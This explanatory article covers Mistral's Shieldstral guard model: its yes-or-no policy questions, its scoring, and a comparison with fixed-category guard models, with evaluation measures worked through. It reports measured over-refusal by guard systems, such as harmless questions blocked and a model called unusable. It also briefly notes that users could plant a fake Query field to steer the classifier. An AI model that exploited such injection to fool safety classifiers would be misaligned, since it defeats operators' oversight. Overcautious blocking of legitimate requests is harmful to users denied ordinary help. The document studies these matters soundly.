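# Shieldstral: safety policies written as yes-or-no questions at runtime

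## What guard models do and what Mistral released

Shieldstral is an AI model that checks text and images against a rule the user writes as a yes-or-no question. It is a guard model, also called a guardrail or safety classifier. Guard models classify prompts to or responses from another AI system, or other content, as acceptable or not. The French company Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 and published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it.

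The company or developer that deploys a guard model, called the operator, decides what content is acceptable. A policy is the operator's rule, or set of rules, about what content is unacceptable. A bank might forbid its chatbot to recommend particular investments, and a learning site for young children might forbid frightening stories that would be fine elsewhere.

Many guard models have a built-in policy in the form of a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories that the developer chose before training and the model learned. Mistral's own hosted moderation service is an example. Its documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, lists eleven categories, including sexual content, self-harm, criminal activity, tailored medical advice and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Shieldstral has no such list. The operator supplies the rule at runtime (also called inference time), when someone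 uses the trained model.

### Where a guard model sits

An operator can place a guard model before the main model, after it, or in both positions. A guard in front checks the user's prompt and can stop it before the main model produces anything. Mistral's hosted guardrails work only in this position, and a request that triggers one gets an error message instead of an answer. A guard behind the main model checks the response before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, but the operator has already paid to generate that answer. Every request passes through the guard, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, so the guard's cost and delay add up quickly, which explains much of the interest in small guard models.

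The content to be judged also varies. According to the model's technical report, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026), it can be a user's prompt, a model's response, the two together, or an image with or without text. Judging the prompt and response together is useful because a response often makes little sense alone. For example, "Yes, about twice that amount" could be about flour or sleeping pills.

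Refusal detection is a slightly different job, in which the guard model checks whether the assistant declined to answer. A refusal is not harmful content, but an operator may want to know how often the assistant refuses.

### Mistakes in both directions

A guard model can miss content that breaks the rule (a false negative) or flag content that does not (a false positive). False positives can also be serious, because they can make a product useless for some of the people it was meant for.

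*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measured both errors on a complete system, in which a guard called Jev sat in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev is unrelated to Shieldstral, but it also returns a probability for a question that the developer writes. The test used 720 prompts that the makers of two public test sets had labelled harmful, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set designed to expose excessive caution. Adding the guard cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 73.2 to 2.4 per cent, but raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. The blocked questions included "What is suicide?" and one about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

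They also tried a mixed arrangement that let low-scoring prompts straight through and blocked those with very high scores. For prompts in between, the language model wrote its answer and Jev checked it. The question about suicide now got through because the answer was harmless, while the judo question stayed blocked. Refusals of harmless prompts dropped to 4.0 per cent, but answers to harmful ones rose to 5.6 per cent.

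XSTest's harmless prompts were chosen because they sound alarming, so ordinary users would probably get false alarms on fewer than one in ten harmless prompts. "Answered" means only that the system did not refuse. One of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful and six safe.

In a larger case, the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. When the guard model flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index of model ability. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist, whose work often involves the word "nuclear", called the model unusable.

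Anthropic had expected complaints of this kind. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because a single serious misuse of biology could be catastrophic. It also describes an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. For this update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its guard model's rules, then prepared new training data and retrained the model. Shieldstral is designed to let operators change the question without retraining the model.

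Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but perhaps not to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that if a rule forbids outputs because of their meaning or effect, no procedure that inspects outputs can enforce it exactly. This result sets no minimum for the average error rate, and a guard can still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

### Precision, recall and F1

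Researchers compare guard models using a few standard measures. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose an operator runs a guard model over 1,000 messages, 100 of which break the rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Guard model lets it through | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the guard model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rule, 80 out of 120, or about 66.7 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guard model flags, 40 out of 900, or about 4.4 per cent.

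F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives about 72.7 per cent. The same result can be calculated from the table by dividing twice the correct flags by twice the correct flags plus all the errors, or 160 / (160 + 40 + 20). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so it is hard to raise F1 by sacrificing one of them. A guard model that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and a precision of 10 per cent. Their ordinary average is 55 per cent, but the F1 is about 18 per cent.

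A poor guard model can score well much more easily on plain accuracy, the share of all messages it gets right. A useless model that never flagged anything would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 messages. In a test by Calvi and colleagues, the base model for Shieldstral, before any safety training, never answered that content broke a rule. Its recall and F1 were zero, but its accuracy was 37.8 per cent because that share of the test items did not break the rule in question.

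F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of messages in the test. Suppose the guard model from the table keeps its 80 per cent recall and 4.4 per cent false-positive rate, but half of the 1,000 messages break the rule. It now catches 400 and wrongly flags about 22. Its F1 rises to about 87 per cent, although the guard model is no better than before. If only 10 messages in 10,000 break the rule in live traffic, the guard model catches eight of them and raises about 444 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. An operator therefore can't use a benchmark's F1 to predict the number of false alarms in a live service, and F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not directly comparable.

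Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags content that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a number called a logit to every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The model family behind Shieldstral has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, according to *Ministral 3* (2026), so each step produces one logit for each of them. Shieldstral's score uses only the logits for "yes" and "no".

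### The release

The technical report has a July 2026 number on the preprint server arXiv. Mistral released the weights on 4 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and announced the model the same day in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). In the announcement, Mistral claims, based on its own benchmark runs, that the model matches open guard models up to seven times its size.

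Mistral built Shieldstral from the smallest model in its Ministral 3 family, a general-purpose language model with an image encoder called Pixtral, which turns pictures into a form the language model can process. Mistral then trained the model further on about 54 million examples, each with "yes" or "no" as the correct answer.

The model's name and technical report give its size as 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), but Mistral's documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), gives 3.8 billion. Both figures probably describe the same model, with different parts counted. The image encoder has 410 million parameters, and the table that holds 3,072 numbers for each of the 131,000 tokens has about 400 million. Without those two parts, roughly 3.0 billion remain for the main body of the language model.

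The model is small by current standards. Mistral says it fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a practical guide with example code, puts the requirement at about 8 gigabytes in one common set-up.

Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists twelve languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Mistral warns there that the model's reliability varies between languages and can fall with very long documents or disguised text, such as encoded or transliterated messages. Mistral trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that range, although the design can in theory accept 256,000.

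Mistral describes Shieldstral as self-hosted only, so operators have to run it themselves and can't send requests to an endpoint on Mistral's servers. That seems not to have changed during the autumn, since Mistral's *Changelog* (2026), which records additions to its hosted services and runs to 22 October 2026, has no entry for Shieldstral. Operators who want Mistral to do the hosting can still use its older moderation service, which has eleven categories. Self-hosting takes more work, but it lets operators check users' messages without sending them to an outside company.

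The documentation labels version 1.0 a "Public Preview", and Mistral lists better multilingual coverage and sturdier handling of long documents among its next aims.

The reason to build a guard model without categories is that products differ so much. Calvi and colleagues give the example of content that is "perfectly appropriate for a cybersecurity research tool" but could be deeply harmful on a mental health support platform. Instructions for reading the messages on another person's phone without leaving a trace would be one example. A security tester may need them to check whether a phone is safe, but a person asking for them on a support platform may be obsessed with a former partner. The researchers write that most existing guard models give the content the same label in both places.

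## Fixed harm categories and the case against them

Mistral presents Shieldstral as an alternative to guard models with a fixed taxonomy. "Fixed" is ambiguous here, because a developer can use a list of harm categories in three ways: to set the labels the model can output, to guide the people or programs that label the training examples, and as part of the guard model's prompt, alongside the content to be judged. The list can be fixed for one use and open for another, and the best-known guard models differ in which uses they fix.

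### Where each model keeps its list

The models from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how early developers began to loosen the fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's moderation classifier is the oldest of them and one of the most rigid. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sorts unwanted text into five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It splits the first three into subcategories for labelling. Those for sexual content run from S0, which covers acceptable material such as sex education, to S3, which covers anything sexual involving minors. The trained model scores text in eight categories: the five main ones plus sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

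This classifier takes a message and returns scores, with no prompt in which an operator could write a rule. An operator who wants a ninth category has to wait for OpenAI to define it, collect examples and retrain the model. Examples can be hard to find. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, only 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats, so they generated some of their training text with a language model.

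Meta's first Llama Guard, from December 2023, already moved its list of harm categories into the prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, on six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The prompt contains the task (judging the user's messages or the assistant's), the numbered categories with descriptions, the conversation and the required output format. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the violated categories, such as O3.

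Inan and colleagues wanted the model to use the category list in the prompt, not just remember the six categories. In some training examples they deleted categories that the content did not violate. In others they deleted the categories that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering. An operator could also leave a single category in the prompt and use the probability of the first output token as a score. This setup is close to Shieldstral's design, which came more than two years later.

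They then tested how well Llama Guard adapted to another developer's list of harm categories, using OpenAI's public test set of 1,680 messages. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.31, the share of harmful messages in the set.

| Method | Area under the curve |
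|---|---|
| Llama Guard without adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| The same with descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

Llama Guard did adapt, but the test was easy. Both category lists cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so the model scored nearly as well as OpenAI's service before anyone changed its prompt. The new categories raised its score by only 0.010, and the descriptions and examples raised it by a further 0.025. Scores were lower when the model had to identify the right category as well as reach the right verdict. Inan and colleagues attribute this partly to their own list, which gave no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors.

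Later versions kept the format and lengthened the list. Meta released Llama Guard 4, which classifies text and images together, on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025), which hosts a copy. It has 14 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and abuse of code interpreters. In the model's documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta invites operators to rewrite the category descriptions for their own purposes. Meta had already offered the Llama Guard 2 template as a basis for custom categories.

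*Shieldstral* classes Llama Guard 4 as non-adaptive and Google's ShieldGemma as adaptive, based on whether the developer designed the policy to be changed at runtime. Llama Guard 4 arguably meets that criterion by Meta's own description. The classification is fairer as a description of the model's training, which centred on Meta's categories.

WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has a fixed harm taxonomy that doesn't appear in the model's prompt or output. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated harmful prompts in 13 subcategories, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. At runtime, the model answers only three yes-or-no questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the assistant's response is harmful. An operator can't ask it about violence alone, or tell from its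 answers that violence was the problem.

WildGuard's definition of harm therefore depends on the labels in its training data, some of which came from other companies' models. For a small set of real user prompts, Rao and colleagues took the labels from OpenAI's moderation service, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label others. So one developer's list of harm categories can influence a guard model whose operator has never seen that list.

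Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, goes back to a visible list of categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives nine: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for user prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to override the main model's instructions). The standard prompt includes the categories and the policy behind them. The model outputs a severity level, a category and, for responses, whether the assistant refused.

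The severity level can be "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The last is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (the Qwen team calls this strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Because the output also names a category, an operator could be strict about self-harm and loose about politics.

To find controversial examples, the team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained one model that tended to flag borderline content and another that tended to allow it, then used both to label the other half. It counted an example as controversial when the two models labeled it differently. The label shows that an example is close to a general line between safe and unsafe, but not which products the content would be acceptable on. A message that is plainly fine on one platform and plainly harmful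 on another may not be near that line.

| Model | What it can output | Categories in its training data | List in its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier (2022) | Scores for eight categories | Five, with finer subcategories for three | None |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | Six | Six, which the operator can edit |
| WildGuard (2024) | Three yes-or-no answers | 13 subcategories | None |
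| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | 14 | 14, which the operator can edit |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Nine | Nine, in a standard prompt |

Some classifiers' harm categories are more fixed than others. OpenAI's classifier and WildGuard don't let the operator write rules. Llama Guard does, but it was not trained on rules from outside its own list.

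### One answer, two lists

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot what to do with some savings, and it replies, "You have ten years until you retire, so put 60 per cent in a global share fund and the rest in government bonds." Would a guard model flag this reply?

By its written definitions, Llama Guard 4 should. Its category S6 covers "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", so the expected output is "unsafe" with the code S6. None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers professional advice. The reply reveals no personal information, breaks no law on its face and insults nobody, so the expected output is "safe". (The models themselves may not always follow their lists.)

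Which list is better depends on the deployment. For the bank that forbids its chatbot to recommend particular investments, Llama Guard 4's verdict is correct and Qwen3Guard misses the violation. But for a licensed investment adviser whose chatbot is meant to give such recommendations, Llama Guard 4 would routinely flag the chatbot's normal output.

For other content, the difference between the lists is reversed. A made-up story about how a government staged a historical event could fall under Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics, which includes deliberate falsehoods about government actions and history. Llama Guard 4's categories for false statements cover only those about living people and how elections are run.

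### Mistral's argument

Mistral AI's case against fixed categories has three premises. The first two come from the technical report, and the company states the third most directly in its announcement of the model.

1. Public safety datasets use incompatible categories, so there is no single correct list for a model to learn.
2. The right verdict on a piece of content depends on the product and its audience.
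3. A model that has learned a fixed list cannot take the product into account unless someone retrains it.

If all three claims are true, the operator has to supply the rule at runtime. The first two are largely right, but the third is too strong as stated.

### How far the datasets disagree

Earlier developers divided harms into different categories. OpenAI's list, for example, separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, while the first Llama Guard put them all in one category. Mistral's researchers had to deal with such disagreements when they combined 11 existing taxonomies to generate some of their training examples. The resulting hierarchy has 73 categories at its lowest level.

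The broad headings, however, are much the same everywhere. A working group at MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs AI benchmarks, compared an early version of its hazard list with 17 others and found similar categories (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, 2024). The group still made its own list because it found gaps in the existing ones.

The sharper disagreement is over where to draw the line within a category. Qwen3Guard's two modes show this because they use the same model outputs and differ only in how they treat the label "controversial". On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the largest version's F1 was 68.9 per cent in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, so neither mode suits both datasets. The Qwen team suspects that some dataset makers let borderline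 prompts pass because they expect the main model to answer them safely, while others want to block them before they reach the model.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set using the same definitions, and their agreement was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral's researchers also found that many public labels were wrong, and removed examples where another language model disagreed with the label.

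So the premise holds, though more for where the lines are drawn than for the category headings. Incompatible datasets make things harder for a developer who wants to train on all of them, but they don't show that a fixed list is bad for operators. Dataset makers might disagree only because nobody has coordinated them, in which case the solution would be a better common list. Mistral's argument for rules at runtime depends on the stronger claim that operators themselves have good reasons to differ.

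### Whether the verdict depends on the product

Whether a message is acceptable often depends on its context. Markov and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 with the message "I will kill you", which their taxonomy labels as violence although it may be acceptable in fiction. Investment advice may also be acceptable in some contexts and not others.

The rules that institutions write for themselves provide broader evidence. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education, human resources and social media. Some risks belong to one field, such as the sharing of intimate images without consent on social media. Others have the same name in different fields but not the same meaning, such as privacy violations in human resources and on social media.

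A general list of harms can miss a whole field of this kind. When Kang and colleagues tested guard models on examples generated from these rules, Llama Guard 4 caught about 76 per cent of the cybersecurity violations but only 3.4 per cent of those based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

One objection to dropping fixed categories is that some content, above all sexual abuse material involving children, is unlawful nearly everywhere, and no legitimate operator needs the freedom to allow it. A fixed category checks for such content even if the operator never thought to ask about it, whereas Shieldstral checks for it only if the operator writes the question.

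Mistral could reply that few categories are like this. The MLCommons list also contains defamation, sexual content and specialised advice, which depend heavily on the place and the product. Even "illegal" means different things in different places. OpenAI's taxonomy has a subcategory for depictions of sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, and Markov and colleagues note that this subcategory follows American law most closely.

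A fixed list also doesn't guarantee that the most serious content gets its own label. OpenAI's classifier and Llama Guard 4 have a separate category for the sexual exploitation of children, but Qwen3Guard has only a general one for sexual content. An operator who has to handle such material differently from adult pornography can't rely on Qwen3Guard's label to distinguish the two. A Shieldstral operator can ask specifically about child sexual exploitation and keep using that question whatever else changes.

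Operators can still forget to ask about a harm, and fixed categories have a real advantage here. An operator could guard against this by adding a broad question such as "Is this content harmful?", since Mistral trained Shieldstral on questions of that type too. The answer would then depend on what the training data treated as harmful, much as it does with WildGuard. The operator would again be relying on the developer's judgement, but without a list of categories to inspect.

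### Thresholds, edited lists and retraining

An operator of a fixed-category model can still adjust what gets flagged. OpenAI's service returns a separate score for each category, so an operator can ignore some categories and set a different threshold for each of the rest. A horror fiction site could ignore the violence score, and a school could set a low threshold for it. Tuning thresholds to suit a policy is an established approach. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content as harmful if it violates a particular policy, and fits the verdict to that policy by tuning thresholds across several narrower classifiers.

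What thresholds cannot do is create a distinction that the model doesn't make. Suppose that a model turns a message x into k scores, s₁(x) to sₖ(x), and that the operator combines them by some rule g, however elaborate:

verdict = g(s₁(x), …, sₖ(x))

Two messages with the same scores get the same verdict, whatever g is. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. A post on how to install cheating software and a post on how to aim better would probably both score near zero in all of OpenAI's categories. Their scores might differ slightly, but there is no reason to expect the difference to depend on whether a post is about cheating, so no choice of thresholds would separate the posts the forum wants to identify from the rest.

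Thresholds are also imprecise where a category does exist. If the horror site ignores the violence category so that a character can say "I will kill you", it also misses real threats between readers that use the same words.

Llama Guard is a better counterexample to Mistral's third premise, because its operator can change the list itself. A pharmacy could rewrite Llama Guard 4's category for specialised advice to cover financial and legal advice but not medical advice, without retraining the model. However, the model may not apply the new description faithfully. Inan and colleagues deleted categories during training to teach the first Llama Guard to disregard whatever was missing from its list. This gave the model no practice with categories outside the original six, and the small gains on OpenAI's test set are weak evidence of how well it would apply rules as unfamiliar as one on game cheating.

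Retraining can also take less time and data than the premise suggests. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard in about five hours on four graphics processors. Inan and colleagues further trained their finished Llama Guard on ToxicChat, which defines unwanted content differently. Llama Guard did about as well with a fifth of the available training examples as plain Llama 2 did with all of them. A company with an open model and a few thousand labelled messages could do something similar.

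But somebody has to write the guidelines and label those messages, which usually takes much longer than the computing. Anthropic's biology safeguards took weeks of work on the rules alone. Operators using a hosted service can't retrain it and have to wait for the developer to extend the list. Mistral's hosted service launched with nine categories, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), and now has eleven. A longer list can also have a drawback, since Kang and colleagues found that newer models in the same series covered more kinds of risk but could do worse on the common ones.

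The third premise should therefore be the weaker claim that a model that has learned one list can adapt only partly to another operator's rule without retraining, and that nobody knows in advance how well it will do so. This still favours a model trained to handle new rules, provided that the training worked.

An operator who writes a rule at runtime can't assume that the model will apply it as intended, since applying an unfamiliar rule is hard even for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues gave models long conversations and a policy of about 20 rules on average, and asked which rules had been broken. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found exactly the right set in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 per cent when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9 per cent when the policy used invented concepts. Missing a single rule counted as a failure,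 so the task is much harder than answering one question about one message.

### The case for a shared list

The best argument for fixed categories is that if every developer and operator uses the same list, outsiders can compare their systems and check their claims. Inan and colleagues had no such standard when they tested Llama Guard in 2023. On their own test set of user prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored 0.856 and Llama Guard, with OpenAI's categories in its prompt, scored 0.847. Each beat the other on data labelled to its own developer's list, which makes it hard to say which was the better guard model.

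MLCommons has tried to supply the standard with a benchmark of 12 hazard categories, presented in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The categories correspond to the first 12 on Llama Guard 4's list, except that the benchmark includes advice about elections under specialised advice, with financial, medical and legal advice.

The benchmark grades chatbots rather than guard models. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a group of specially trained models judges each answer against a written standard. The chatbot then gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each category. Companies can use the grades to compare a product with others or with its own earlier versions, and third parties can verify the results.

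Guard models can also use shared categories. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, Meta based Llama Guard 4's categories on the MLCommons taxonomy and added one for code interpreter abuse. An operator whose chatbot gets a poor grade for privacy can look for a guard model that does well in the matching category. These comparisons get harder when each operator writes its own questions. Two companies may both report that they block 95 per cent of violent content but define violent content quite differently, and a company could narrow its question without telling anyone.

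A list can be shared without being built into a model. An operator could give Shieldstral the 12 MLCommons categories as 12 questions, and MLCommons or a regulator could publish the exact wording and threshold for everyone to use. Questions written at runtime may also be easier to audit in one respect. Zhang and colleagues argue that explicit policies make the criteria open to inspection, whereas an auditor would have to infer what counts as "harmful" for WildGuard from tens of thousands of training examples. But the wording shows only what the operator asked, so an auditor would still have to test the model's answers, and test them again whenever the question changes.

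The first version of AILuminate also deliberately treats all places alike, and Ghosh and colleagues leave regional requirements and cultural differences to later versions. The bank with its rule on investments can't wait for those versions. It could run the 12 standard questions for comparison and add its own, but Shieldstral answers one question at a time, so each extra rule requires another pass through the model.

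## The request and the score

Each call to Shieldstral contains a system message and a user message. The system message is the same for every operator and tells the model to decide whether the document "meets the requirements" of the query and the instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The operator fills in three fields in the user message. Instruct holds an instruction, Query holds a question, and Document holds the content to be judged.

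### The three fields

The Instruct field describes the context and how strict the model should be. An operator might write that the model is reviewing posts on a forum for nurses and should apply a lenient standard. In its model card, Mistral suggests three levels (strict, moderate and lenient) and recommends using the same instruction throughout a product. The field can also list categories to watch for, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm.

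The Query field must hold the policy as a full yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text describe deliberate physical harm?", not a keyword like "violence" or a statement like "Violence is forbidden". Mistral advises asking about one rule at a time, so an operator with a long policy has to split it into several questions.

For the bank that forbids its chatbot to recommend particular investments, a complete request could look like this:

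| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | Mistral's fixed wording |
| Instruct | You are checking replies from a retail bank's chatbot. Explaining how a product works is acceptable. Apply a strict standard. |
| Query | Does this reply recommend a particular investment? |
| Document | You have ten years until you retire, so put 60 per cent in a global share fund and the rest in government bonds. |

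The answer should be "yes". In a similar example from Mistral's practical guide, a chatbot tells a user to put all their savings into Bitcoin, and the model scores it 0.972. A licensed investment adviser could keep the same document and ask a different question, such as whether the reply recommends an investment without mentioning its risks.

The document can also be a conversation. The operator then labels the speakers, for instance with "User" and "Assistant" in square brackets, and specifies in the question whose words the model should judge. Guard models can confuse the two speakers. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a harmless prompt and with a harmful one. When the prompt was harmful, the share of responses called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 points for WildGuard. It did not rise for Google's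 ShieldGemma, which has separate templates for judging prompts and responses. The study did not test Shieldstral, whose operators have to make the distinction themselves by asking about "this prompt" or "this response".

An image goes between two pieces of text, with the instruction and question before it and any caption after it.

All three fields are plain text in the same message, so a user could type a fake Query field into the content. The operator can strip the field names from users' text before sending it, but this won't stop subtler attempts to steer the answer.

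### A template from search engines

The phrase "meets the requirements" is odd in a moderation prompt, because a violent message "meets the requirements" if the question is about violence. The phrase almost certainly comes from search engines, where it makes more sense.

Many search engines work in two steps. A fast method collects perhaps 100 documents, then a slower model, called a reranker, sorts them. A pointwise reranker scores each document separately against the search query. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of pointwise rerankers called Qwen3-Reranker. Each model receives an instruction, a query and a document, and treats relevance as a yes-or-no question.

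Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version prints the full template. Its system message is identical to Shieldstral's, except that it has "Instruct" where Mistral has "Instruction". The three fields have the same names and order, and the example code calculates the score the same way. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends the template to images and video.

Shieldstral's request format matches Qwen3-Reranker's too closely to be a coincidence, though Mistral's technical report doesn't cite Qwen3-Reranker. Qwen published its models more than a year before Shieldstral came out, so the format is not new. Mistral's contribution is the training that adapts it to moderation.

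A search engine only needs scores that put documents in the right order, because it shows the best ones first. The size of the score also matters for a guard model, which has to reach a verdict on each document by itself.

### How two logits become a score

The model reads the whole request in one pass. If z_yes and z_no are the logits for "yes" and "no", the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

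This is the probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_yes) gives

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

which is the logistic function of z_yes − z_no, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 5 to both leaves the score unchanged. This is also why Mistral's example code can use log probabilities instead of logits. For any one request, each log probability is the logit minus the same constant, which cancels out.

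The formula also works backwards, so the logit difference can be calculated from a published score:

z_yes − z_no = ln(s / (1 − s))

The table does this for three examples from Mistral's guide.

| Document | Question, in short | Score | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for exercises to build core strength | Does it promote physical violence? | 0.003 | −5.8 |
| A user asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people | Could the result be unsuitable for children under 10? | 0.531 | 0.12 |
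| A user asks how to hurt someone without getting caught | Does it promote physical violence? | 0.986 | 4.25 |

A logit difference of 4.25 means that "yes" is about 70 times as probable as "no". At 0.12, "yes" is only 1.13 times as probable. The score changes quickly when the difference is near zero and slowly when it is far from zero. Adding 1 to the difference would raise the scary story's score from 0.531 to about 0.75, but the score for hurting someone only from 0.986 to 0.995.

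### Choosing a threshold

In the scary-story example, the instruction tells the model that it is moderating a children's educational platform. The operator's system flags the request at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a stricter threshold of 0.3, but lets it through at a more permissive 0.7. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to logit differences of −0.85, 0 and 0.85. The request's score is so close to the default threshold that a small change in the wording of the question could reverse the verdict. Neither verdict is obviously wrong, since some eight-year-olds love stories about monsters.

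An operator who wants to catch more can lower the threshold or write a stricter instruction. Lowering the threshold predictably flags everything the system flagged before, plus some extra content. A new instruction changes the logits, so some scores could rise and others fall. Mistral's technical report doesn't measure how far words like "strict" and "lenient" move the score. Thresholds are also easier to test, because an operator can save the scores once and try different thresholds without running the model again.

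### What a high score means

The score shows how strongly the model favours "yes", and what "yes" means depends on the question. Mistral's guide demonstrates this with a message that calls someone an idiot and promises that they will "get what's coming" to them. It puts three questions to the model about this one message:

| Does the message contain ... | Score | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| hate speech against a protected group? | 0.007 | −5.0 |
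| harassment or personal attacks? | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| threats of violence or harm? | 0.798 | 1.4 |

These scores fit the message, which is plainly an insult but doesn't mention a protected group and only implies a threat. Their sum, about 1.8, can exceed 1 because each score comes from a separate call and a message can break several rules at once. An operator can set a different threshold for each question. With a threshold of 0.8 for threats, for example, the system would narrowly miss this one.

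Another option is to list all the categories in the Instruct field and ask whether the content is unsafe under any of them. This takes only one call, but a high score doesn't show which category the content fell under.

The same format works for detecting refusals, with a question such as "Does the assistant refuse to answer the user's request?" A high score then means that the assistant declined, so the system should record the response and not block it.

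Some questions reverse the meaning of the score. If the question is "Is this image safe?", a high score means that the image is acceptable. Mistral's example code flags anything above the threshold, whatever the question, so here it would flag the harmless images and let the harmful ones through. The operator can rephrase the question or use 1 − s as the score.

The model was trained on both ordinary and reversed questions, at least for images. According to *Shieldstral*, about 30 per cent of the question wordings in the image data are reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" But the model answers each question separately, so an image that scores 0.9 for "Does this image show violence?" might not score about 0.1 for the reversed question, as it should. An operator could check this on a sample of images, and large disagreements would be a reason to distrust the scores.

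### One token and no explanation

Shieldstral is fast mainly because its answer is a single token. A language model can process all its input tokens in parallel, but it has to produce its output one token per pass. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict may need a hundred passes or more.

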